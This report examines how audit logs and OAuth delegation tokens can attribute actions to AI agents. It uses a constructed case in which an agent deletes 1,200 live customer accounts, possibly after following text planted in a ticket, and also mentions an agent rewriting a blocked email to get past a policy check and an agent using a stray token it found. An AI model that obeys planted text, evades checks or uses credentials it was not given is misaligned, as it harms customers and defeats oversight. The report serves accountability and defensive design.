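Customers of Entra, Microsoft's identity service, can register an agent and give it either its own identity or a user account like an employee's. Microsoft's guide to these logs describes a property called `agentType`, for which any value except `notAgentic` indicates that an agent was involved. The property describes the account, not the program using it. Microsoft applies `notAgentic` to standard users, so an agent that borrowed the engineer's ordinary account would presumably get that label too.

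It's less clear how much of this a customer sees without extra work. Microsoft's FAQ for the same product said in May 2026 that audit logs "don't distinguish agent identities" by default, and told administrators to look up each identity separately. The guide presents `agentType` as a change to the log's format, so the FAQ may have been out of date. Even with the new property, actions by an agent's user account appear among those of human users, and a program that retrieves the logs through Microsoft's API must specifically request two of the values. Microsoft's *Extend Sign-In Log Monitoring to Cover Agent Identity Traffic* also warns that customers' existing alerts don't recognise the new values, so a company that doesn't update its alerts may collect the right data without anyone looking at it.

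Google's log entries can show several steps of delegation. In one sample, a user creates a short-lived credential for a service account and uses it to set up a message queue. The entry contains the service account's address, and a field called `serviceAccountDelegationInfo` contains the user's. Google calls this impersonation, but it is closer to delegation as defined above, since the user remains visible. The customer has to enable Data Access logs to record the user creating the credential. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform audit logging information* also puts reads and writes of user-provided data in this category. Customers can't turn off the logs of administrative changes.

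A second field, `serviceDelegationHistory`, covers work that Google's own services do for a user. These services use accounts that Google calls "service agents", which are unrelated to AI. Google says it can be hard to tell from the logs whom these accounts were acting for, and only some of them fill in the field. The `oauthInfo` field identifies the application acting for a user, which might show that a request came through an agent product. Google's reference also includes a `callerAgent` object for "information set when the caller is an agent", but lists no fields for it. For now, the customer's best option is to choose Agent Identity when deploying the agent and to enable logging. The log then shows both the agent and the user when the agent acts on the user's behalf.

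GitHub, where programmers store and review code, goes furthest in marking agent activity, though chiefly that of its own agent, Copilot. GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* lists fields for whether an agent performed the action, the person who initiated it, and the agent's session. With the session field, an investigator could find the particular run without much searching. Code changes by Copilot's coding agent also link to the session's logs, according to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026).

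These fields appear by default once a business customer has enabled the agent, but GitHub keeps audit events for only 180 days. GitHub says the audit log covers agent activity on its website but not the prompts that users send to Copilot from their own computers. Since July 2026, large customers have been able to try a separate stream of prompts, responses and tool calls. An administrator must switch it on, according to GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026). If the engineer gives another company's agent her personal GitHub token, nothing in GitHub's documentation suggests that the log would mark its requests as an agent's.

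### Surveys of what organisations can tell apart

The most widely quoted figure is that 68 percent of organisations can't clearly distinguish agents' activity from people's. It comes from *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), by the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit industry body. The CSA surveyed IT and security professionals online in January 2026 and received 228 responses. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire, but the CSA's analysts interpreted the results.

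The 68 percent in Security Point Break's *AI Agent Overload* (2026) may overstate the problem, because it is the share of respondents who couldn't "very clearly" tell the two apart. If "very clearly" was the wording of the top answer, the figure includes respondents who can tell them apart fairly well. With 228 responses, even a random sample would have a margin of error of about six percentage points in either direction, and an online survey of people who chose to answer is unlikely to be random.

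In the same survey, 52 percent of organisations said their agents use workload identities, which belong to programs, 43 percent said shared service accounts, and 31 percent said human users' identities. These add up to more than 100 percent, so many organisations evidently use more than one arrangement. The answers don't establish the CSA's summary, "Most AI agents borrow identities", because the percentages count organisations, not agents, and the most common arrangement needn't involve borrowing. But even if the figures are off by ten points, sharing accounts is common, and the resulting logs would have the gaps described above.

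Some 74 percent of respondents also said that agents often receive more access than they need, and 52 percent said that agents at least sometimes inherit access meant for people or other systems. The published figures don't separate agents with their own identities from agents with borrowed ones, so we can't tell from them which arrangement leads to more excess access. Separate identities let an organisation grant agents less access, but somebody has to set those limits, and only 9 percent of organisations said that their identity and access team was mainly responsible for agents' access.

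In another survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), commissioned by the identity vendor Strata Identity, 84 percent of organisations doubted they could pass a compliance audit focused on agents' behaviour or access controls. Both surveys measure respondents' confidence, and both sponsors sell remedies for the problem. A better test would be to give an organisation's security staff fifty entries from their own audit log, some from agents and some from people, and count how many they could correctly identify as one or the other.

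## Why the usual audit tests pass

An auditor who visited the engineer's company after the hypothetical deletion would spend most of the visit testing controls, the rules and mechanisms a company uses to limit what can go wrong. For each control, the auditor asks for evidence that it existed and that people followed it, usually a sample of accounts, changes or log entries. Six of these tests are relevant to the deletion. In this example, the agent used the engineer's own token and the company is reasonably well run.

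### Six tests of the deletion case

In an access review, the auditor takes the list of users who can delete customer accounts and checks that each user needs this permission for their job and that a manager has recently confirmed it. The engineer's job occasionally calls for it, so she belongs on the list and the review passes. A strict auditor might fairly object that someone who needs a permission so rarely shouldn't hold it every day, but that objection would apply even if the agent had never run.

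The auditor also checks that each person has her own user ID and that nobody shares a password. The company passes because only one person uses the engineer's account. That result is debatable, since she has given her token to something that makes its own choices, which looks a lot like sharing it. An auditor who knew about the agent might well fail the company. But the log doesn't show the agent, so the auditor would have to hear about it from the engineer or find it in a list of the company's tools. A shared service account would have hidden the agent less well, but the company would have done worse on this test because the auditor would have seen the sharing immediately.

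Separation of duties means splitting a sensitive job between two people so that neither can finish it alone. A clerk who can add a new supplier shouldn't also be able to pay one. A company probably wouldn't require this for cleaning up test accounts. Even where a company does require it, agents can weaken the control without failing the audit test. If one engineer's agent proposes a deletion and a colleague's agent approves it, the log contains two names, but both agents may run on the same model and have read the same ticket.

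For change approval, the auditor samples recent changes to live systems and checks for a record that someone other than the author approved each one. Deleting accounts is routine data work, so the auditor may not count it as a change. If the auditor does, the company may have the request to remove inactive test accounts with a manager's approval on it. But the manager approved only a description of the task and never saw the 3,000 accounts the agent picked.

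If a setting pointed the agent to the live database, this test could reveal that someone had changed the setting without approval, provided the company treats an agent's settings as part of a live system. That would be a useful lead, but it wouldn't prove that the setting caused the deletion, because a planted ticket from the same week could have caused it instead. If a colleague had approved the wrong setting, the test would pass.

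The auditor can test whether the log is complete by comparing the accounts missing from the database with the deletions in the log. There are 3,000 of each, so the log passes.

Anomaly detection is the test the company is most likely to fail. Monitoring software is meant to flag events like 3,000 deletions from an account that normally makes a handful a year, and if nobody received an alert, the auditor would want to know why. Suppose an alert did go out, but the accounts were gone by the time a security analyst read it. The analyst called the engineer, who said she was clearing out test accounts, which was true as far as she knew. The analyst then closed the alert. The auditor finds a prompt, documented response, and the company passes again.

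Apart from the possible unapproved setting, all this evidence would be the same whether the agent misjudged "inactive", followed planted text or worked on the wrong database. It covers the engineer's permissions and the commands that reached the database, and the three cases differ only in what happened before those commands arrived.

### The non-repudiation control

The federal non-repudiation control, AU-10 in NIST's catalogue of safeguards, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, does address who acted. It calls for "irrefutable evidence" that an individual, or a process acting on behalf of one, performed certain actions, according to Open Security Architecture's *AU-10 Non-repudiation*. Each organisation specifies which actions. For cloud services at its High level, FedRAMP has set a minimum list that includes adding, modifying, deleting and approving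 data, according to *AU-10 Non-repudiation (H)*, a page from the software vendor Cloudaware. A company under those rules would have to cover the deletion case.

The company could probably satisfy the control with the log it has. The engineer's token is genuine, nobody has tampered with the entries, and the company can prove that either the engineer or a process using her authority deleted the accounts. It can't prove which, but the control joins the two with an "or", so an auditor could reasonably accept the evidence. An auditor might also read the control more strictly, because its guidance describes services that determine whether an individual took a specific action, and the log can't establish that.

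The words "on behalf of" are also a problem. If the agent widened the deletion because a stranger's text in a ticket called for it, the agent was probably no longer acting on the engineer's behalf. The company would then have convinced the auditor of something false, and neither could tell from the log.

### Five conditions for a verdict

Checklists like these start from the controls. Nian and colleagues start from the verdict an auditor should be able to reach, and work back to what the record must contain. They write the verdict as

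$$V = (s, c, \nu, r, \sigma)$$

where $s$ is the action, $c$ is the context in which it happened, $\nu$ is the finding on whether it complied with a stated rule, $r$ is the responsible party or chain of parties, and $\sigma$ is the protection against anyone altering the record. Each element needs its own kind of evidence, which gives five conditions.

They call the condition for $s$ *action recoverability*, and they measure it in two ways because a log can cover every action and still be nearly useless. A log that shows an agent called a database but omits the query covers the action, but nobody can use it to reconstruct what the agent did. In the deletion case, the database log does well on both measures if only deletions count as actions. But the agent also read a ticket and settled on a criterion, and the log records neither.

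Lifecycle coverage, the condition for context, concerns retries, refusals, approvals and handovers. Nian and colleagues give the example of an agent that tries to send an email, is blocked by a policy check, rewrites the text, and sends the new version after a person approves it. If the record contains only the last step, the auditor can't tell an ordinary email from an attempt to get round the check. Nian and colleagues found that existing tools represent retries and approvals poorly.

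To measure responsibility, they trace the chain from the program that acted back to the person who started it, and count the links the log names before the first gap. The chain in the deletion case has two links, the agent and then the engineer. With a borrowed token, the log correctly names the engineer but omits the agent, so the count is zero. A log that names only the agent recovers one link, and a log that names both recovers the whole chain.

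Recovering the whole chain still wouldn't expose a stranger who had planted text in the ticket, because nobody delegated anything to him. Nian and colleagues allow for such cases by replacing the chain with a network that links each party to those its output influenced. An investigator could find the stranger in that network if the record included the ticket.

The remaining conditions are policy checkability, meaning that an auditor can check the rule from the record, and protection of the record against tampering. The paper argues that an audit needs all five conditions, since any one can fail while the rest hold, but it gives no formal proof that the list is complete. It also doesn't yet include a full audit of a working system under the scheme.

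### When the record can't decide a rule

The paper's result about missing fields concerns checkability. Checking a machine-checkable, or "structural", rule against a record has three possible outcomes: the agent complied, the agent violated the rule, or the record is insufficient to tell (written $\bot$).

Let $F_\pi$ be the set of fields that a rule $\pi$ needs. The proposition says that if some field in $F_\pi$ is missing from every entry in the record $\mathcal{L}$ that could bear on the rule, then $\pi(\mathcal{L}) = \bot$. The proposition holds because the auditor needs every field in $F_\pi$ to decide the rule. Different entries may supply different fields, but combining them can't supply a field that none of them contains.

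Nian and colleagues call this "not a deep result", and it follows almost directly from what it means for a rule to need a field. In the deletion case, the agent's name is missing from all 3,000 entries, so an auditor who reads them all is no better off than after reading the first.

The proposition is a little too strict for conditional rules. If deletions of more than 1,000 accounts need approval, an auditor can see that someone who deletes ten has complied, even without an approval field. But if approval counts as one of the fields needed to check the rule, the formal definition makes the rule undecidable. The obvious fix is to let the set of needed fields depend on the case.

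The authors also define a structural policy decidability rate, the share of an organisation's rules that its record can decide:

$$\text{SPDR} = \frac{\text{number of rules with the outcome "complied" or "violated"}}{\text{total number of rules}}$$

Suppose the engineer's company has eight rules on deleting accounts. Its log contains the time, user, command and result of each request, and the company is considering adding a field that names the agent, if there was one.

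| Rule | Fields needed | Outcome with the present log | Outcome with an agent field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only users on an approved list may delete accounts | User, command | Complied | Complied |
| Users may delete accounts only in working hours | Time, command | Complied | Complied |
| Nobody may delete accounts under a shared user ID | User, command | Complied | Complied |
| No user may delete more than 5,000 accounts a day | Time, user, command, result | Complied | Complied |
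| After ten refused deletions, a user must stop for the day | Time, user, command, result | Complied | Complied |
| No agent may delete more than 100 accounts a day | Time, command, result, agent | Undecidable | Violated |
| A person must approve an agent's deletions beforehand | Time, command, agent, approval | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| An agent that has read text from outside the company may not delete accounts | Time, command, agent, material read | Undecidable | Undecidable |

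An auditor can use the present log to determine compliance with five of the eight rules, a rate of 62.5 percent. The company has complied with all five, so an auditor who looked only at those rules would find nothing wrong. Adding the agent field to the log makes it possible to check a sixth rule, which raises the rate to 75 percent and shows that the company broke that rule thirty times.

The order in which a company adds fields matters. If it had added an approval field first, the rate would have stayed at 62.5 percent. If nobody approved the deletions, the field would be blank, but a blank is acceptable when the engineer typed the commands herself, and the log still wouldn't show whether she did. Once the agent field is there, the approval field adds another rule and brings the rate to 87.5 percent.

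Neither field would help the company tell which of the three histories happened, since the agent was the same in each and nobody approved anything. A field for the material the agent had read would help more and bring the rate to 100 percent. Even with that field, the agent might have read an outsider's innocent ticket and then misjudged "inactive" on its own. In that case it would have broken the last rule, even though the ticket had nothing to do with the harm.

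A plainer weakness of the rate is that it counts every rule equally. The company could write eight more rules about working hours and user IDs, all decidable from the present log, and raise its score from 62.5 to 81 percent without recording anything new. Nian and colleagues admit that they have no guidance on what score is good enough. The rate is probably most useful to a company that settles its list of rules first and then checks which ones it can't decide.

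The frequency of such gaps in practice is harder to establish. Nian and colleagues report that a scan of six open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. In 64 percent of the findings, a tool accepted unchecked input from the model. They reason that such a system is unlikely to produce trustworthy records, but this seems to me weak evidence of missing fields, because a tool can accept a dangerous command and still log it completely.

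The scan also relied on the authors' own tool. When they ran a later version on OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, automatic triage classed 615 of its 680 findings as likely false positives, mostly because OpenClaw deliberately gives its extensions broad privileges. The false-positive rate for the six projects may be much lower, but 617 isn't a count of real defects.

### The Horizon convictions

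The UK Post Office spent years treating account records as proof of what people had done. In 1999 it began using Horizon, an accounting system designed by Fujitsu, across its branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office blamed the branch's subpostmaster. Computer Weekly's *Court rule that fuelled Post Office’s prosecution rampage* describes how the Post Office threatened subpostmasters with prosecution to make them cover shortfalls that didn't exist.

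Courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015, according to the Law Gazette. That is over fifty a year, compared with an average of six a year before the Horizon software was introduced, according to Computer Weekly. A roughly ninefold rise in apparent dishonesty that coincided with new software should have led people to suspect the software.

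A High Court case between subpostmasters and the Post Office, which ended in December 2019, established that computer errors had caused the shortfalls, according to Computer Weekly. The Court of Appeal later ruled 39 convictions unsafe because they rested on Horizon evidence, The Justice Gap reports, and the government eventually decided to overturn hundreds.

A change in the law of evidence had made such prosecutions easier. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had barred computer-produced documents from evidence unless someone showed that the computer was operating properly, or that any fault hadn't affected the document. In 1995 the Post Office told the Law Commission, which was reviewing the section, that the rule was "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint". Parliament repealed the section, and since 2000 courts in England and Wales have presumed that a computer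 was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. If such evidence emerges, the party relying on the computer must prove that it worked, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025).

The retired barrister Stephen Mason, in *The presumption that computers are reliable*, describes the threshold for rebutting the presumption as low in principle. In practice, a subpostmaster had to find faults in a system that somebody else had built and ran. How much the presumption contributed is disputed. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* says its writer knows of no subpostmaster's case in which anyone quoted it. The presumption may still have contributed, because a prosecutor who doesn't have to prove that a computer worked has little reason to mention the rule.

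The presumption still applied in March 2026. The Ministry of Justice had asked for evidence on reform in 2025, and Baroness Chakrabarti had proposed an amendment to the UK Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill* that would have brought back section 69. She proposed a redrafted version on 10 March. Lord Keen, a Conservative, said the need to remove the presumption was "now clear" and mentioned both the Post Office and the growing use of AI, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). Lord Beamish complained in the same debate that the "absurdity" of treating computer evidence as reliable remained.

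Horizon's records showed money missing when none was, whereas the database log in the deletion case is accurate. The mistake is to conclude from it that the engineer chose to delete 1,200 customers. Bringing back section 69 would do little for her, because the company could show that its database was operating properly, and the court would then admit the log and could still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

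The ministry's proposal might not help her much either. It would cover evidence generated by software, including AI, but exclude emails between people and evidence that a device merely captures or records. A log of an agent's commands is a faithful recording of something that software generated, so lawyers could argue either that the proposal covers it or that it doesn't. An email that an agent wrote and sent from an employee's account would look like an ordinary message between people.

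### Whether ordinary controls are enough

A sceptical manager could reply that the company doesn't need to solve any of this. It can hold each credential's owner responsible for everything done with it, give each user or program only the access its task requires (least privilege), and ask a second person to approve large deletions. The owner's name is in the log, and the other two controls would have prevented the harm.

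A rule that holds owners responsible for what is done with their credentials is quick to apply and needs no agent trace. It can also be fair if the engineer knew the rule and was free to decide whether to lend her token. She would then have a good reason to give the agent a narrower credential. NIST's argument that logging deters misuse holds here because she chose to lend the token, even though she didn't choose the deletion.

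Least privilege would have done more, because it would have protected the customers in all three histories. If the test accounts were in a separate database, the company could have given the agent access to that database alone, and no misreading, planted text or wrong setting would have let it reach a live customer's account. If test and live accounts shared a database, the company would have had to mark each test account reliably and limit the agent's permission to marked accounts, which takes some work.

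A second approval could also have caught the mistake, provided the approver looked up some of the accounts. Of the 3,000 accounts the agent chose, 1,200, or 40 percent, belonged to live customers. Checking five at random would have given the approver a better than 90 percent chance of finding at least one live customer, and checking ten would have raised that to about 99.4 percent. But an approver who saw only "remove 3,000 inactive test accounts" would have had no particular reason to refuse. The mandatory peer review that AWS introduced after the Kiro interruption also depends on reviewers checking more than the description of a request.

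These controls are worth having regardless of one's view of audits, and a company with little money should probably buy them first, but they don't replace an audit. Nian and colleagues answer a similar objection, that blocking harmful actions matters more than auditing them, by pointing out that an allowed action still needs a trace. Any harm that gets past a company's preventive controls will come from an action those controls allowed, and the company will then have a valid credential in its log and the same questions about it.

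The owner rule also produces the same name in every history, although the company would need to respond differently in each. If the agent misjudged "inactive", somebody has to define the word. If a stranger planted the text, the company has to remove the ticket and restrict who can write to the system. If the company stops investigating once it has the engineer's name, it may send her for training and leave the ticket where another agent can read it. The Post Office also had a named person for every shortfall, which gave it less reason to look for faults in Horizon.

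Whether it is fair to hold the engineer responsible depends on how much choice she had. If her employer told her to use the agent, supplied no other way to connect it and set targets for its use, she decided very little. The company can still ask her to explain what she requested, since she probably knows that best. Disciplining her for a ticket she never saw is much harder to justify, and an employee who expects to be disciplined that way has a reason to keep quiet about using an agent.

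Some of the repair doesn't depend on knowing who is to blame. The company can restore the 1,200 customers' accounts from a backup and apologise before it knows why they disappeared. But if the agent's setting still points to the live database, the next request to clean up test accounts could delete the accounts again.

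## Recording who delegated to whom

Before the database in the constructed deletion case can log both the engineer and the agent, it has to receive a token that names both. Companies usually get tokens from an authorisation server, which checks who is asking and issues tokens that other systems accept. Many of these servers use OAuth 2.0, a framework that lets a person give a program limited access to a service without sharing her password. *RFC 8693*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, adds a procedure called token exchange, in which a program trades one token for another. The document is on the standards track of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards. Its examples involve web services and administrators' accounts, but an agent can use the same procedure.

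### Getting a token with both names

In the deletion case, the exchange could go as follows:

1. The engineer signs in, and the authorisation server issues a token that identifies her.
2. The agent, which has a token of its own, sends both tokens to the server. The engineer's is the `subject_token`, for the party on whose behalf the agent wants to act, and the agent's is the `actor_token`. The agent also names the database and the permissions it wants there.
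3. The server checks both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for this engineer. Her token may contain a `may_act` field that names the agent. If it doesn't, the server applies the company's own rules.
4. The server issues a new token that contains both names, and the agent sends it to the database with each deletion.

The actor token is optional. If the agent sends only the engineer's token, the server can still issue a new one, but it will contain only her name. This is impersonation, and the database would log the same entry as it does for a borrowed token. Sending both tokens doesn't guarantee delegation either, because Jones and colleagues let the server decide whether to put both names in the new token. A company that wants the agent's name in its logs has to configure the server to include it and check the tokens the server issues.

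The server should also verify which program is asking for the exchange. Otherwise, anyone with a stolen token can trade it for tokens to other systems, and so can an agent that finds a stray token in a file, as the one at PocketOS did.

### Reading the token

The new token might contain the following text, which is constructed and simplified:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://customer-db.example.com",
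  "exp": 1789482600,
  "sub": "engineer@example.com",
  "scope": "accounts:read accounts:delete",
  "act": {
    "sub": "account-cleanup-agent"
  }
}
```

In OAuth, each field is called a claim. The first, `iss`, identifies the issuer, which here is the company's authorisation server. The server normally signs the token, so the database can check where it came from and whether anyone has changed it.

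`aud` (audience) identifies the system that should accept the token, here the live customer database. If the engineer expected the agent to work on a test copy, this field is an early sign of a wrong setting. It isn't proof, because the agent would have needed the same audience in the other two histories, where it worked on the live database from the start.

`exp` is the expiry time in seconds since the beginning of 1970, in this case 14:30 UTC on 15 September 2026. The agent made its deletions at about 14:02, so the token was still valid.

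`sub` identifies the subject, here the engineer on whose behalf the agent acts. An issuer may use a pseudonym to protect her privacy, in which case an investigator needs the server's records to find out who she is.

`scope` lists the permissions. Here it allows deleting accounts but doesn't limit which accounts or how many. Each service defines its own scopes, so the server could issue a narrower one, such as `test-accounts:delete`, only if the database's owners had created it.

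The `act` claim identifies the actor, which is the agent. It holds only information about the actor's identity, so the company can't use it to give the agent an expiry time earlier than the token's.

The exchange happens once and doesn't tie the new token closely to the old one. If the engineer changed her mind at 14:01 and revoked her original token, the agent's token might well have kept working until 14:30. A company can arrange for revoking the first token to revoke the second, but the standard doesn't make this a general feature of token exchange. A valid token at 14:02 is therefore not proof that she still wanted the agent to act.

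### A second agent

Suppose the cleanup agent only compiles the list of accounts and hands the deletion to a second agent that specialises in database work. The second agent exchanges the token it received, together with its own, and gets a new one that includes:

```
"sub": "engineer@example.com",
"act": {
  "sub": "database-agent",
  "act": {
    "sub": "account-cleanup-agent"
  }
}
```

The outermost actor is the latest, and the most deeply nested is the earliest. To follow the delegation in order, an investigator starts with the engineer and reads the actors from the inside out. Someone who reads from top to bottom could easily conclude that the engineer delegated the work to the database agent, which she may never have heard of.

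Under RFC 8693, the database must base its access decision only on the top-level claims and the current actor, and treat earlier actors as "informational only". The standard gives no reason for this, but the database has little reason to trust the entries for earlier actors. Only the latest issuer's signature supports them, as McGuinness (2026) points out in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, a draft that builds on the standard. The company therefore couldn't rely on the standard to make its database refuse a request because an agent earlier in the chain had been reading outsiders' tickets.

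The earlier actors are more useful to an investigator. In this version of the deletion case, the cleanup agent picked the 1,200 customers and the database agent worked through a list. If the database logged only the current actor, the investigator would start with the database agent and might take some time to find the cleanup agent.

### Where the chain breaks

South considers existing OAuth methods adequate when an agent stays within one organisation's systems and works while its user is present. The simple deletion case meets both conditions, so the engineer's company could use these methods to record her name and the agent's, though longer delegation chains are less reliable.

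RFC 8693 allows nested actors but doesn't define common rules for building or preserving the chain they form. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) describes a request that passes from A to B to C to D. Every exchange can be valid even though D receives no standard account of the path. One server might keep all the earlier actors while another keeps none. If the same agent exchanges a token twice, one server might list it twice and another once, and an investigator could mistake the repetition for a second agent.

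Sometimes no token exchange happens. The cleanup agent could pass its own token to the database agent. An ordinary bearer token works for whoever holds it, so the log would attribute the database agent's deletions to the cleanup agent.

The chain can also end at a tool. Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting AI models to tools and data. An agent signs in to an MCP server, which makes its own request to the database or other service. In October 2025, South noted that MCP had not fully standardised how the server should authenticate for this second request, and that developers often wrote their own solutions. If a developer uses a service account, that request identifies neither the engineer nor the agent. MCP also let programs register themselves as clients under names they chose, which don't help an investigator much. According to South, self-registration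 produces many anonymous clients.

Many companies infer the agent from `client_id`, which identifies the application that requested the token, instead of using an actor claim. As McGuinness explains, this doesn't work when several agents share a registration or when a request passes through intermediary services. The investigator then can't tell from `client_id` which agent acted, just as with a shared service account.

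Some work doesn't follow a single chain of delegation. If the cleanup agent divided its list among three helpers, each helper would need its own token with its own sequence of actors. An investigator could link the three sequences through a common identifier. Merged work is harder to record. If one agent combined lists from two others and then deleted the accounts, a single sequence of actors could include only one of the two source agents.

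### Passing on less authority at each step

Each agent should pass on no more authority than the next one needs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 primary sources, describes a well-formed system as one in which authority can only shrink as it moves away from the person who granted it. The engineer might be able to read, create, change and delete accounts, while the cleanup agent only needs to read and delete them. The database agent already has a list, so it only needs permission to delete.

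Token exchange lets an agent ask for a smaller scope than the one it has. Jones and colleagues suggest limited scopes and short lifetimes to reduce abuse, but they leave the decision to the server and its policies. South lists the lack of a clear way to reduce scope as one of the risks when agents create sub-agents.

Requesting a single token for several services can also give an agent more authority than anyone intended, because the token carries every requested permission at every one of those services. Suppose the cleanup agent needs to read tickets and to read and delete accounts. If it requests one token with read and delete permissions for both systems, it can also delete tickets, including one with planted text that an investigator will want to see. Requesting a separate token for each system would avoid this.

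However, limiting the types of operation the agent could perform would not have protected the customers. A database agent that could only delete could still have deleted all 3,000 accounts. To protect them, the company would have needed a scope that covered only test accounts, or a fresh check before each deletion. Surapani and colleagues favour checking every tool call when the agent makes it, taking account of the task and the chain of delegation.

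### Proposals to repair the chain

Several groups of engineers have written IETF drafts that address these gaps. An individual draft represents only its authors' views, while a working-group draft has the backing of one of the IETF's committees. Both kinds expire after six months unless someone updates them.

#### The actor profile and verifiable chains

McGuinness keeps the nested `act` claim and adds rules for using it. Each actor entry must include a name and an issuer, so that nobody confuses one company's `database-agent` with another's. It should also include a type, such as `ai_agent`. When a new actor joins, the server adds it as the outermost entry and leaves the older entries unchanged. If the resulting chain is too long, the server must refuse the request rather than drop the earliest names. For work that crosses organisations, the draft recommends support for at least four actors.

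These rules would help investigators a good deal, because a missing actor would point to a fault or a departure from the draft, whereas under RFC 8693 it may mean nothing. The draft still relies on the servers that issue tokens being trustworthy and carefully run, and it doesn't specify which agents may act for which people.

Prasad and colleagues try to reduce that reliance on the servers. Their six profiles combine two kinds of evidence with three levels of disclosure. In the "declared" profiles, the authorisation server attests to the chain. In the "verified" profiles, each actor also signs a proof of its step, and the token carries a running commitment to those proofs that an auditor can check later. With either kind, a company can choose full disclosure, which shows the receiving system every actor; subset disclosure, which shows the actors that the server selects; or actor-only disclosure,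 which shows only the latest actor.

A company has reasons to disclose less. The draft's examples include a merger review, where recipients presumably shouldn't learn who everyone involved is, and a pipeline for bank payments. But in the two-agent deletion case, an actor-only token would keep the cleanup agent's name out of the database log. The draft partly compensates by giving the workflow one lasting identifier. If the database logged that identifier, the investigator could use it to look for the missing agent in the authorisation server's records.

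Within one company, the declared profiles are probably sufficient, since the company already trusts its own server. Signed proofs are more useful when two companies disagree about whose agent took part, if someone has kept them. They show that software with the agent's key took a particular step, but not whether the agent was following planted text, because it would sign its proof the same way in either case.

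#### Transaction tokens

One request from outside a company can set off work in many internal services. In *Transaction Tokens*, Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman (2026) propose that the company exchange the incoming token at its boundary for a signed token that lasts only minutes. The new token identifies the user or program and includes details of the original request, such as selected parameters and the caller's network address. Each internal service receives this context and can detect unauthorised changes to it, so even the last service can identify whose request it is handling.

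The proposal is meant for systems under a common set of security controls, and it doesn't require a person to be present. An internal program may start a scheduled task and request a token by impersonating a user it selects based on the information it has. The engineer's name could therefore appear in a token for a cleanup that ran while she was asleep.

Raut (2026) argues in *Transaction Tokens For Agents* that the basic token format contains too little information about agents. The proposed format identifies the user in `sub` and the agent that obtained the original access token in `act`, and both stay unchanged for the whole transaction. A new claim, `agentic_ctx`, records the first agent, the current agent and the number of steps. The company's token service updates this claim each time another agent takes over.

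This conflicts with how McGuinness uses the actor claim. In the two-agent deletion case, the outermost `act` would name the database agent under McGuinness's rules and the cleanup agent under Raut's. An investigator who didn't know which draft the company had followed could blame the wrong agent. Raut also allows a token service without a registry of agents to fill in the current agent from `client_id`, a shortcut McGuinness criticises.

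#### Asking the user about a particular agent

The token exchange in RFC 8693 can take place without the user seeing anything. *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Thilina and Dissanayaka, 2025) proposed that the application name the agent in a `requested_actor` field when it asks the user for access. The user would then consent to that specific agent, and the agent would identify itself with an actor token before receiving access. The draft has expired, but this doesn't mean that the IETF rejected the idea, since a draft also expires when no one updates it.

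In *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) separate proof of the agent's identity from evidence of what the user agreed to, and combine both with rules for delegation between agents. Most of the parts come from other drafts, four of which they describe as companions to their own. A company that adopted the framework early would depend on all of those drafts becoming stable.

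| Proposal | Parties the token would identify | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Actor profile (McGuinness) | The engineer and every agent in order | Individual draft of 30 April 2026, with an expiry date of 1 November 2026 |
| Verifiable actor chains (Prasad and colleagues) | The engineer or an alias for her, and all, some or none of the agents, depending on the profile | Individual draft of 15 June 2026, with an expiry date of 17 December 2026 |
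| Transaction Tokens (Tulshibagwale and colleagues) | The engineer, with details of the original request | Working-group draft of 30 July 2026. In August the group had reached consensus, with December 2026 as its target for submission to the IETF's steering group |
| Transaction Tokens For Agents (Raut) | The engineer, the first agent and the current agent | Individual draft of 22 May 2026, with an expiry date of 23 November 2026 |
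| On-behalf-of-user extension (Thilina and Dissanayaka) | The engineer, the application and the agent | Expired individual draft, last revised on 25 August 2025 |
| Integration framework (Liu and colleagues) | The engineer and the agent, with a companion draft for further agents | Individual draft of 6 July 2026, with an expiry date of 7 January 2027 |

Transaction Tokens is the furthest along, but it does the least to identify agents. A company that needs a delegation chain soon could use RFC 8693 and write its own rules for it, perhaps borrowing McGuinness's requirements to name each actor's issuer and never shorten the chain. The company would have to revise those rules if the IETF later settled on something else.

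### What a complete chain leaves out

RFC 8693 doesn't require the database to log the actor. If the log contains only the engineer's name, the investigator can check the authorisation server, which may have kept records of its token exchanges. If the token had a unique identifier and the database logged it, the investigator can use it to match the two sets of records. Otherwise, the investigator has to compare times, which won't reliably identify the agent if two agents held valid tokens for the engineer at 14:02.

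Older systems may accept only a username and password. A company can put a gateway in front of such a system to check the agent's token and then sign in as the engineer or a service account. Only the gateway's log then links the agent to the deletion. If the agent can also connect to the database directly, the log will not include what it does through that connection.

The chain also omits people who influenced the agent without delegating anything to it. Surapani and colleagues arrange authority in five layers: the user, the deployer, the main agent, its sub-agents and the systems they act on. A nested actor claim lists the user and the agents, but not the employee at the deployer who configured the agents. In the history with the wrong setting, the investigator is looking for this employee. Surapani and colleagues track where content came from, such as the planted ticket, separately from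 who delegated authority.

They also argue that a person should be able to trace an agent's action to whoever authorised it, check that it stayed within what the authoriser delegated, and contest it afterwards. In their review, they found few documented deployments that reliably allow all three. In the deletion case, a perfect chain would meet the first requirement by leading back to the engineer. It would help much less with the second, because `accounts:delete` fits a request to remove a few test accounts just as well as a request to remove every customer.

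South traces part of this difficulty to the way people instruct agents. When a user presses a button marked "delete", her intent is clear. When she writes a sentence or forwards an email, the agent has to infer both the task and how much authority she meant to give it. The token records the resulting permissions, but not her words or how the agent interpreted them.

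## Recording the instruction, the approval and the inputs

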